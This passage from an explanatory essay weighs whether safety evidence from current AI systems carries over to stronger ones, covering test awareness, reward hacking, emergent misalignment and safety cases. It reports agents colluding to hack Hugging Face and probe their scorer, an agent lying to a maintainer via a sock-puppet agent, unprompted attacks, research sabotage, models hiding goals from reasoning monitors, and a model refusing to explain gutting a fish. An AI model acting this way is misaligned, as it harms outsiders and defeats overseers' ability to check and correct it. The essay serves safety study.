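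A reviewer of the essay thinks it overstates its case. In the reviewer's view, current systems do so many different things that they probably capture some of the human brain's important methods, and a model that learns to predict what people do might come to pursue goals itself. But the reviewer agrees that today's successes don't show that alignment is easy, because the theories that predict a catastrophe also predict roughly the good behaviour seen now. Those theories predict trouble when an AI has a complicated goal, must act in situations that nobody can rehearse properly, and is capable enough for its mistakes to be catastrophic. According to the reviewer, no existing system met all three conditions. If so, today's good behaviour is about equally likely whether alignment stays easy or becomes hard later.

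### Barak's case for learning as we go

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of current ones. He infers that lessons from current models should apply to more powerful ones, but also that a safety method that shows no sign of working now probably won't work later. He doesn't think AI will become safe without deliberate effort. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but it took 50 years to cut the death rate roughly a hundredfold, and he doesn't think AI developers have that long.

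In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, an AI called Sable becomes dangerous during a 16-hour run on 200,000 chips. Barak doesn't believe that an alignment method would work one day and fail completely after such a run. He expects a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and thinks that any tendency to act secretly would show up as it grew. If developers are heading for disaster, he expects them to see growing harms long before one that could kill everyone.

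So he has said what would change his mind, which few people in this dispute have done. A series of growing harms should make him more worried, so by the symmetry rule their absence should make him less worried.

His critics describe a case in which the warning would not come. Suppose every hostile system above some level of ability can hide its aims reliably, but taking over requires a much higher level. Researchers could then study only the hostile systems below the first level, and would have to hope that what they learned still applied at the second, with no way to check it in between. Systems between the two levels would have to wait for their successors, like Bostrom's AI that doesn't mind being switched off. Barak thinks it unlikely that a model would care only about taking over and also identify with later models. But a model could wait without identifying with its successors if it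 expected them to want what it wants, and models that one company trains in similar ways might well have similar aims.

Another reply is that current methods make failures rarer but not less severe. If a model misbehaves once in a million conversations instead of once in a thousand, its developers have made progress. But the remaining failures could still be serious, especially if the model by then has access to a laboratory or a bank.

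### Alignment by default

Some researchers go further than Barak and think alignment is happening by default. On their account, a model learns from human writing what people regard as good and bad, and a modest amount of further training is enough to make it prefer the good. Each well-behaved model can then help train the next.

They also have an answer to Bostrom. Many existing models write out their reasoning before they act, and these researchers think the models aren't clever enough to hide a plan there unless training has taught them to. As of 2025, they said, nobody had seen a model plan to take over the world in its written reasoning. They question why later models would suddenly acquire such plans if models that would reveal them have none.

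This is a better argument than pointing to polite answers, because reading a model's reasoning might reveal strategic systems that an ordinary test misses. If only 100 of the 200 strategic systems in the table passed, instead of 190, there would be 180 harmful systems among 560 passes, and a pass would lower the risk to about 32 per cent instead of 42.

The argument works only while a model's written reasoning matches its actual reasoning. If developers train a model against reasoning they dislike, it may learn to write more innocent reasoning without changing its underlying reasoning. Future models might also reason in a form that nobody can read. A later model's aims could also develop gradually. A system that answers questions for a few minutes at a time may have no plan to take over because it has no goal large enough to need one. Ngo worried that goals would grow as systems took on longer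 and more open-ended work. In that case, a model could accurately report having no such plans now and still be a poor guide to its successors.

### Gradual change and good judgement

Barak and Yudkowsky disagree partly about whether AI will change gradually or abruptly. But gradual growth in ability doesn't guarantee gradual change in conduct. An employer could raise the sum that a dishonest employee handles from ten dollars to a billion in small steps, and she might steal nothing until the sum was large enough to disappear with. The employer would get earlier warning from many dishonest employees who disagreed about how much was enough, because some would steal early and get caught.

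Safe behaviour in weaker systems is better evidence about stronger ones if a hostile system cannot reliably tell when it would succeed. Suppose that, in each generation before it is strong enough to win, a hostile system has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it could, and that it then tries and is caught. The chance of no attempt in five generations is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If safe systems never make such an attempt, five generations without one should lower a 50 per cent risk of hostility to about 25 per cent.

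If a hostile system misjudges its chances only 2 per cent of the time, five quiet generations are still about 90 per cent likely, and the risk falls only to about 47 per cent. If it misjudges them 20 per cent of the time but ability jumps after a single generation, the risk falls to about 44 per cent. The optimists' argument therefore requires both gradual change and hostile systems that often misjudge their chances. The calculation also assumes that each generation makes its mistakes independently. If one company trained them all in much the same way, they might all be cautious together, and a long quiet period would be weaker evidence of safety than the calculation suggests.

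AI systems will probably get better at judging whether misbehaviour would succeed as they become more capable. If so, safe behaviour is better evidence of safe aims in a weaker system than in a stronger one, because a weak system with harmful aims is more likely to overestimate its chances or mistake a trap for a real opportunity. Researchers can partly measure this judgement in existing systems by offering them what looks like an unguarded opportunity and checking whether they recognise it as a test.

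## What has been observed as AI systems have become more capable

AI systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. In a 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found that the rate at which a model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during a single training run. Most of the evidence about newer systems comes from tests, so this affects how reliable that evidence is.

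### Tests that models recognise

If a model recognises only 20.6 per cent of its test runs as tests, the results can't understate its misbehaviour by much. Suppose it misbehaves in 4 per cent of all test runs, but never in one it recognises as a test. Its rate in the other 79.4 per cent of runs is then about 5 per cent, only about a quarter higher than the measured rate. If it recognised 90 per cent of its tests, the real rate would be 40 per cent, ten times the measured one. The trend in recognition is more worrying than the level, and a model may also recognise a test without giving any sign of it.

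Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, said in a November 2026 lecture that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for. Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug* describes more direct evidence from an experiment in which Apollo changed what models believed about the preferences of the grader, the user, OpenAI or EU law, and then reversed those beliefs. The models' behaviour followed only the grader's supposed preferences.

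A model that seeks a grader's approval could behave well wherever it expects a competent grader who wants good conduct. That good behavior would be little evidence of how it acts in other situations, just as a cook's inspection record is little evidence of his usual hygiene if he washes his hands only when he thinks an inspector is present. The cook's habit doesn't suggest that he wants to harm anyone. The danger is in situations where the model could earn a better mark by deceiving the grader or interfering with the grading.

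Engineers use the term *reward hacking* for when a model scores highly by a strategy that its developers didn't intend. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, finds that more capable models do this in more sophisticated ways and that models increasingly cheat on tests. He wrote the report for Yudkowsky's institute, which has a clear position on AI risk, but people outside it report something similar. If reward hacking becomes more sophisticated as models improve, that is fairly direct evidence that safety does not automatically carry over to more capable models. It doesn't show whether developers can correct the problem as fast as it changes.

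### Harm that nobody asked for

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported that a newer OpenAI model attacked targets outside its task more often than an older one. The tests were simulated, and OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse were switched off. An early version of GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's flagship model, made such attacks without being asked in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

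This counts against safety carrying over, because the more capable model did more than four times as much harm. But the figures only cover completed attacks, which depend on both willingness and skill. The results would look much the same if both models had tried to attack in 30 per cent of runs, with Sol succeeding in a fifth of its attempts and Astra in nearly all of them. Astra would then be more skilled than Sol but no more inclined to attack. The harm to targets would be the same either way, but the difference matters for predicting how the next model will behave, since a rising inclination to attack needs a different remedy from a constant one.

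*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports another AISI test from earlier in the year that Christiano described. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude had posted malicious code to complete a challenge, and a human maintainer of the software was in its way. The agent lied to the maintainer, and a second agent posed as a user of the software to make the request look reasonable. This case shows that a current model can treat a person as an obstacle and plan around them, though one case can't show how often this happens.

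The July attack on Hugging Face was real. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, investigated it with Redwood Research and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the main aim seemed to be to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Testing one agent at a time could not have revealed this kind of cooperation. The attack ended on 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI says it did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

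In *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* (Patel, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the incident might be the clearest warning shot people ever get. A summary in Christiano and Wiblin's edition of Christiano's lectures compares the incident with an attempted takeover. The agents ended up in control of the computers that ran their own evaluation. According to the summary, the main things missing were a view of humans as obstacles to overcome and an ambition to take over completely. The Claude agent in AISI's test did view humans as obstacles to overcome, but nobody has reported both traits in the same system.

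Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is more sceptical. Its writers, who disclaim any expertise in AI, see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They accept that the agents violated instructions, broke into outside databases and covered up cheating, and that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. The disagreement is therefore about whether agents that pursue a score would go on to pursue control, not about whether the incident was harmful. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, is alarmed by the incident but lists several ways a similar one could end well. For example, an agent might get its reward and lose interest in the computers it had captured, or people might notice in time. The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence that capable agents will break rules to get a score, but much weaker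 evidence about what they would do next.

Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. It is bad news that a newer model in the series still overstepped its limits, but OpenAI found the fault before the public could use the model, which is how Boaz Barak expects developers to learn. By 19 November, the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi lists among that week's new models in *AI #195*.

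### Better conduct and greater risk

Anthropic has published some of the best evidence for the optimists. In August 2026, it reported a study in which AI systems doing their own research mitigated ten failures that the company had set as targets. If AI can do useful safety research, old safety methods don't have to work on new systems, because each generation of AI could help produce new methods for the next.

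The study is weaker evidence about the failures that worry pessimists most, since nobody can set a target for a failure they haven't thought of. An automated researcher might also try honestly to solve a hard problem and produce a wrong solution that looks right to both it and the people who check it. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano expects large parts of AI development to become extremely hard for humans to follow, so that people will need AI to review other AI.

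Developers also publish a *system card* with each major model, which describes its abilities and the results of safety tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview reports both better measured alignment and greater risk. These can both be true if, for example, a new model misbehaves a tenth as often as the old one, but each failure does 20 times as much damage because the model is more capable and has wider access. The expected harm would double, even though the new model would seem safer to anyone who looked only at its conduct.

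Anthropic rated the alignment risk from Claude Opus 5 as "very low" and the risk from its successor, Opus 5.5, as "low". The higher rating might reflect worse conduct, greater ability or less confidence in the tests, so it doesn't by itself show that alignment got worse. But by Anthropic's own assessment, its safety work did not keep the risk from rising. Both ratings are still low, so a reader who trusts them should be mildly reassured about existing systems.

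### Narrow training and general conduct

Some researchers hope that a model's good behaviour in one area will spread to others, because bad behaviour does. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues gave a well-behaved model a little extra training on code with security flaws. Its output then included a declaration that it was a Nazi, along with other bad behaviour on subjects unrelated to code. They named this effect, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds, *emergent misalignment*.

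Owain Evans, whose team discovered this effect, explains in an interview by Qureshi (2026) that a chatbot plays the part of an assistant, and the extra training changes that assistant's character. Human writing contains many people who are bad in general, but hardly any who are malicious when writing Python and good in everything else. A generally bad character is therefore easier for the model to learn. When OpenAI repeated the experiment, its model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona".

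Evans expects the same mechanism to work in the other direction, so that training a misaligned model on a small set of very ethical answers would improve its conduct elsewhere too. But he points out that developers need good conduct to be very reliable, because even rare bad conduct can affect many people. If a billion people use a chatbot each month and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of encountering seriously misaligned behaviour, about a million people will encounter it. Developers also want a particular kind of good conduct, whereas almost any kind of bad conduct will do harm.

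Yudkowsky and Soares call the experimental result suggesting that good behaviors correlate a positive but minor update (*What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, If Anyone Builds It). They think it shows that relatively weak AIs may be more useful than they had expected, but they give two reasons why it matters little for superintelligence. First, they argue that a model's idea of goodness is probably only roughly right, and that a superintelligence pursuing it very hard would produce a bad outcome. As an example of a flawed idea of goodness, they mention Llama 2, an old model that refused on ethical grounds to explain how to gut a fish. Second, they argue that a model can have an idea of goodness without being driven by it. Current models can profess virtue after one kind of light training and vice after another, and nobody knows how to make a model robustly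 pursue one of its ideas.

Their first reason depends on the superintelligence pursuing goodness without limit, an open-ended goal that LeCun and Pinker doubt it would have. A slightly mistaken idea of goodness does less damage in a system that only answers questions. Their second reason is harder to dismiss. Evans guesses that most of a model's sophisticated behaviour comes from the character it plays, with no alien agent hidden underneath, but he adds that reward hacking may be an exception.

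Evans's later experiments also give the second reason some support. His team trained a model on ordinary recipes mixed with a small number of harmful seafood recipes. When asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when the question was about the maritime industry, it suggested something like stealing cargo from ships. This is *conditional misalignment*, in which a model behaves well except in contexts that resemble its bad training data. Evans found that a model could still have this kind of problem when the bad data was diluted with good data, or when the model was trained on good behaviour afterwards.

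Ordinary tests would often miss behaviour that depends on a rare trigger. If the trigger appears in one prompt in 1,000, a test of 500 random prompts has a 61 per cent chance of never including it, while a service that handles a billion prompts would receive it about a million times. Filtering the training data might not help either. Evans's team trained a model on 90 harmless facts about an unnamed man, such as his taste in music, which together matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. The model identified itself as Hitler and expressed his political views, though the training data contained no politics.

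It isn't clear that more capable models are more prone to these problems, and Evans says the effect of scale is not well understood. He is more confident that larger models can still have these problems and can do more harm when they do. Anthropic trained a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks, then used it in a real codebase for safety research, where it tried to sabotage the research. A weaker model would probably have been too poor at coding to do this.

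### Monitoring the reasoning

The Anthropic model sometimes revealed its goals in its written reasoning. When a user asked about them, it wrote that it really wanted as much reward as possible but would say something that people liked better. Evans thinks written reasoning is useful for catching misalignment in current models, which are not very strategic, but he isn't sure how long it will stay useful.

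Monitoring a model's written reasoning may already be getting less useful. *anthropic has some alignment problems* quotes a report by The Information, according to which a technique that improved Astra's performance also makes it reveal less of its thinking, which makes it harder to monitor for bad behaviour. OpenAI has not found this to be a problem with Astra in practice. But if future models write down less of their reasoning, the optimists' argument that no model has been seen plotting in it will be weaker.

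Researchers may be able to replace some of what they lose. Evans's team has trained a language model to describe another model's internal activity in ordinary words. Such tools can recover information that a model is hiding, but some of the explanations they produce are made up. Evans thinks they might detect a harmful trigger once something has activated it, but he is less optimistic about finding one that is dormant, as the seafood model's was most of the time.

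### Why the results are hard to compare

To test fairly whether safety carries over to newer models, evaluators would need to run the same tests on several generations under the same conditions. AISI's comparison of Astra and Sol comes close, but it covers only two models and one kind of harm. Over a longer period, evaluators have to replace tests that have become too easy or too familiar, and a newer model may score better because its test was easier. If they keep the old tests, models may get better at recognising them.

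Testing a model with its safeguards off is a sensible way to learn what the model itself tends to do. It reveals much less about the risk to the public, because customers normally use a model with its safeguards on. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and assume that a model is well behaved because the product rarely causes harm. The product may contain a badly behaved model and a good filter, and the filter might not hold against a more capable model.

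Incident counts also mislead because they rise with the number of agents in use. If companies run ten times as many agents as last year and each is just as likely to misbehave, there will be ten times as many incidents, and safety will seem to have gotten much worse. Investigators have also looked harder since July, which could raise the count further.

Companies write most of the reports and choose what to publish, which is a reason to discount flattering results more than embarrassing ones. OpenAI had little to gain from reporting that its agents had attacked another company, so readers can reasonably believe that report. Warnings can also serve someone's interest. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), in Spanish, relays Gizmodo's remark that some AI safety organisations raise money and that urgency helps them. In *Personal statement on joining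 the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) asks the world to judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Zvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has since agreed to let in some form of embedded outside evaluators. Most of the published evidence still does not meet Christiano's standard.

### Christiano's reading of the evidence

Christiano helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, later led AI safety work for the US government, and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. He gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November, speaking only for himself. He mainly argued that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover, he means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He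 thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, though not necessarily everyone.

He argues that developers train models by rewarding high scores, which produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. According to the summary that accompanies the lectures, penalising the cheating sometimes produces cleverer cheating instead of honesty. He regards the available fixes as promising but partial. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, in Romanian, reports his view that nobody has yet shown that two of the main fixes work, namely using weaker models to supervise stronger ones and monitoring a model's written reasoning.

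In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three, according to Infobae. By mid-November he put the risk of takeover over the next year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 (Patel, 2026, *We could be 12 months away from AIs*). He also said takeover would be something like a coin flip if companies built AI in the fastest and easiest way they could. He has no quantitative model behind these figures and calls any such number a subjective opinion.

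The recent evidence Christiano cites is mostly about the speed of AI progress. The Center for AI Safety, a research group, tests AI systems on freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. Christiano said the systems did under 2 per cent of these jobs acceptably a year ago and now do about 40 per cent. He was also struck by the progress in mathematics in October, and by METR's view that AI progress has sped up sharply, which it reached after three of its researchers spent weeks with private data at Anthropic. METR could not publish the data, so outsiders can't check it. These findings could justify expecting dangerous systems sooner, but they are not evidence that models' conduct has got worse since September. Someone who thinks alignment is going well could accept all of them without becoming more worried.

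According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The overall odds may be better, because developers could use several approaches. If three each had an independent 40 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 78 per cent. But they probably aren't independent, since a model that can hide its reasoning might also deceive a weaker supervisor.

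The most developed case against Christiano's reading comes from researchers who think recent models have refuted older fears. They point out that capable systems have behaved like many different sorts of people rather than like single-minded optimisers, and that the bad characters seen so far were easy to recognise and developers learned from them. They also hope that each well-behaved model can help with the next, and cite an experiment in which people with little expertise, helped by AI, successfully supervised a more capable misaligned model.

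Their opponents answer that the failures were easy to recognise because the models were not yet very capable. They also think that a misaligned model wouldn't need to be able to seize power itself, because it could pass its aims on to a successor it helped to design and leave seizing power to that model. One of Evans's experiments makes this a little more plausible. His team taught a model to prefer owls and had it produce seemingly meaningless sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, and the effect was strongest when both models came from the same base model, as successive models from one company might.

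The AI researcher Gary Marcus accepts that AI could make cyberattacks and biological weapons worse, but he sees no credible way for humanity to die out in the near term, according to Antena 3. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that Geoffrey Irving strongly disagreed when Yudkowsky said in an August debate that aligning a superintelligence is beyond the reach of current institutions. Irving still puts the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent, so a person can think the problem is soluble and also expect that people may well fail to solve it.

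### What people can learn from systems they can still stop

Evidence from existing systems can refute general claims about AI. Since July, nobody can plausibly claim that software attacks outsiders only when a person tells it to. If Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview is right, pessimists also can't claim that greater capability always brings worse measured conduct. Incidents involving existing systems can also show how well people supervise them. OpenAI took a week to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face, and that delay in its monitoring would matter even if its next model behaved perfectly.

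None of these systems can show how an AI would behave once people could no longer stop it. The Hugging Face agents took control of some computers, but OpenAI could still shut them down. No record of the incident shows whether the agents would have stopped after getting a good score if nobody could have interfered.

For now, bad test results are more informative than good ones. If a model attacks an outsider to raise its score, its training produced a fault, whatever the model would do with more power. A model that passes may be safe or may have recognised the test, and the second becomes more likely as models get better at recognising tests. By the symmetry rule, a pass is still some evidence of safety, but that evidence will weaken with each generation unless researchers can build tests that models can't tell from ordinary work.

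## What evidence would meet the burden, and who now demands it

Even if models couldn't tell a test from ordinary work, the test would only cover systems that people can still stop. Physicists have twice faced a similar problem, when they had to rule out a global catastrophe before running the experiment that might cause it. They succeeded both times, but they had a kind of knowledge that AI developers lack.

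### The atmosphere and the collider

In 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb wondered whether it would ignite the atmosphere. The explosion might heat nitrogen nuclei enough to fuse, and the energy released might heat the surrounding air enough to spread the reaction around the world. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that such reactions could not release energy faster than the atmosphere would lose it, according to Homeland Security Newswire.

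Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a Los Alamos report of August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei react much more readily than anyone had reason to expect. Even on that assumption, the hot air lost more energy than it gained at every temperature. The lowest ratio of losses to gains was about 1.6, and only a bomb far bigger than any then planned could have reached it.

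They ended by recommending further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. They also gave no acceptable probability of disaster. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped the work if the chance of disaster had reached about three in a million, but Bethe later denied that there had ever been any such chance. The people who judged the risk were also building the bomb, in secret, and they feared that Germany would build one first. This was a poor procedure by the standards that Tegmark sets for AI companies, though it reached the right answer.

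CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was more open about its Large Hadron Collider, which it switched on in 2008. Some people feared that the collisions would create microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth. Five physicists, most of them from CERN, reviewed this and several similar fears and found no danger. They pointed out that cosmic rays hit the Earth with energies at least as high as the collider's, and have already produced as many collisions here as the collider's whole programme would if it were repeated about a million times.

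The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed the objection that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would shoot straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider might move slowly enough to stay. They looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are so dense that they would trap any kind of black hole that could threaten the Earth, even a fast one. Cosmic rays have been hitting these stars for a very long time, and astronomers still see many old ones. A panel of outside physicists then checked the safety review and endorsed it.

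In 2005, long before their present arguments about AI, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found another gap. The Earth's survival is weak evidence that such disasters are rare, because nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed. They instead used the ages of planets to estimate that natural disasters of this sort destroy a given planet at most about once in a billion years.

### What AI developers can't calculate

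In both cases, physicists could apply well-tested laws to an event nobody had produced before. They could answer the bomb question by comparing two rates, and nitrogen behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching. For the collider, more energetic collisions than those CERN planned had already occurred in nature.

Nobody can calculate from a model's design what it will be able to do, let alone whether it will try to gain control of anything. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), tracks progress by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, or small piece of text. A lower score means better predictions. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that appeared as the logarithm of this score fell: fluent conversation at about 0.99, productive step-by-step reasoning at about 0.91,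 and major advances in mathematics and cybersecurity below 0.8.

Pachocki says it wasn't obvious beforehand that these abilities would appear at those levels. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.7 and 0.68. Unlike the bomb physicists, who knew which reaction they were afraid of, he doesn't know what these abilities will be, and he says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

Evidence about an AI's safety is worth gathering even if nobody can derive that safety from first principles. Regulators approve drugs after trials, though nobody derives a drug's safety from the laws of physics, and AI developers can run far more trials than a drug company can.

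### What a clean record can show

If an agent fails each task independently with probability *p*, its chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3, so a tester who sees no failures in *n* tasks can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 tasks without a failure, the upper limit is 0.1 per cent. Lowering it to one in a million takes three million tasks without a failure.

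With a limit of 0.1 per cent, a company that runs a million tasks a day could still have 1,000 failures a day. That might be tolerable if a typical failure is a badly worded email, but not if it is an attack on a hospital.

By the same rule, a million natural runs of the collider programme without disaster show that the risk from one more is at most about three in a million, which happens to be the figure Buck attributed to Compton. The physicists needed the argument from stars partly because the Earth's record has the flaw Tegmark and Bostrom noticed.

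The rule assumes that the trials are independent. OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages before hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, so counting 1,200 agents as 1,200 separate trials would have been badly wrong. Similarly, 3,000 runs of one model are 3,000 trials of that model but only one trial of the method that produced it. To learn by counting alone how often the method produces a dangerous model, a company would have to train thousands of models and find out which were dangerous.

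The limit also applies only to conditions like those tested. If a model recognises when it is being tested, even a million clean trials put no limit on what it would do with a real opportunity.

### When the argument itself is wrong

A company could therefore try to argue from some deeper understanding of its system, as the physicists did. But the argument could contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, took the collider as their main example and pointed out that a calculated risk is correct only if the calculation is sound. The full risk is

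P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose scientists calculate a risk of one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that their argument contains a serious error, in which case the risk would be one in 1,000. The possibility of error then adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the risk they calculated. If the same argument had given a risk of one in a trillion, the full risk would still be about one in a million.

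Good physicists make such errors. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about six megatons. It yielded 15, because one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel reacted when they had assumed it would stay inert. Their estimate was off by a factor of 2.5, which is more than the 1.6 margin in the worst case of the atmosphere calculation, so Konopinski and his colleagues were right to ask for more work.

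A second argument helps a lot if it doesn't share the flaws of the first. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the risk in the example falls to about two in a billion. CERN's defenders based their arguments on cosmic rays, dense stars and Stephen Hawking's prediction that tiny black holes evaporate. These arguments relied on some of the same physics, so they weren't fully independent, but a mistake in one wouldn't necessarily have ruined the others.

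Arguments about AI are much less secure than this. Someone who sees a 10 per cent chance that a company's safety argument is flawed, and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if it is, should put the risk at 1 per cent or more, whatever figure the company calculates. The formula also applies to predictions of disaster. Yampolskiy's estimate of 99 per cent rests on his argument that control is impossible. A reader who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that argument is wrong, and would put the risk at 5 per cent if it is, should estimate the overall risk at about 71 per cent, which is still alarming.

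### Safety cases and when they expire

A safety case sets out a company's argument step by step, so that critics can look for flawed steps. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer et al., 2024) adapts the method to AI and describes four main kinds of argument.

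An *inability* argument is that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. A company can support it by showing that the system fails at some necessary step, provided the tests brought out the system's full abilities. The argument fails once a model gains the missing skill. Since July, OpenAI has no longer been able to argue that its agents can't break into another company's computers.

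A *control* argument assumes that the system may be hostile and relies on the barriers around it, such as monitoring and restricted access. The company can test these barriers by getting a model to attack them as hard as it can. Suppose a monitor catches 99 per cent of attempts. If the company blocks each attempt it catches but lets the agent carry on, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63 per cent. If it shuts the agent down the first time it catches one, the agent has to succeed on its first attempt, which has a 1 per cent chance of working. So the company has to show how it would respond when the monitor catches an attempt, as well as how often the monitor does so. A control argument no longer holds once a system can outwit its monitors or find attacks that the testers couldn't.

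A *trustworthiness* argument is that the system could do great harm but wouldn't. This argument can still hold as ability grows, but the evidence for it gets weaker if more capable models are better at recognising tests. A *deference* argument is for systems that people can no longer assess themselves, and relies on AI advisers that people have already found credible. If the advisers are untrustworthy, every system they approve is in doubt. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to begin with inability arguments and rely more on the others as their systems improved.

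A company can also write a safety case without really looking for danger. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. An AI company with a long record of harmless products would be tempted to make the same assumption.

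### What OpenAI proposes

In an essay published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki says he wants developers to agree on how to evaluate new models, and to *red-team* the safety cases (deliberately search them for weaknesses), by the time anyone first uses the models. He also proposes "common limits" that companies would promise not to cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a good enough milestone is a successor to the present method of monitoring a model's written reasoning (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. But Pachocki set no first limit and no date (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*).

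Perplexity alone would be an awkward basis for a limit. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, with a total score of 1.4 for the whole word. A model that treats the word as a single token scores 1.4 per token, while one that splits it in two averages 0.7 and seems far more advanced. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit that ignored this would bind Anthropic first. Boaz Barak and others connected with OpenAI quickly replied that it wouldn't be hard to adjust for the difference.

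Perplexity also leaves out the improvements that companies make after a model's first stage of training. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. A limit based only on perplexity would have missed nearly all the progress between them. Pachocki does want to use other measurements alongside perplexity, and he admits that companies' scores are hard to compare. According to InfoCom, outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, because the figures come from the company's internal code.

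On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, generalized the idea, saying that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, they would focus on whether people can monitor the models, since OpenAI finds that this gets harder as models improve. They didn't give a number for the threshold or say who would judge the demonstration.

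They also argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. If they are right, a trustworthiness argument isn't enough for a superintelligence, however strong the evidence. OpenAI therefore wants to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and the two think society should set those limits.

Zach Stein-Perlman raises a more basic worry about such a rule in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. He says we have no way to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, even if it is, and are unlikely to find one soon. He prefers limits on computing power, or mandatory delays before companies use new models. Neither requires anyone to prove safety, but somebody would still have to decide when to relax them.

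### What Anthropic proposes

Anthropic has put forward two very different sets of rules. One was a draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress, which Politico obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would have tested the models, and the companies could have paid them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

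That draft required the government to establish an imminent danger, so the company would have won whenever the evidence was unclear. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates thought the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it.

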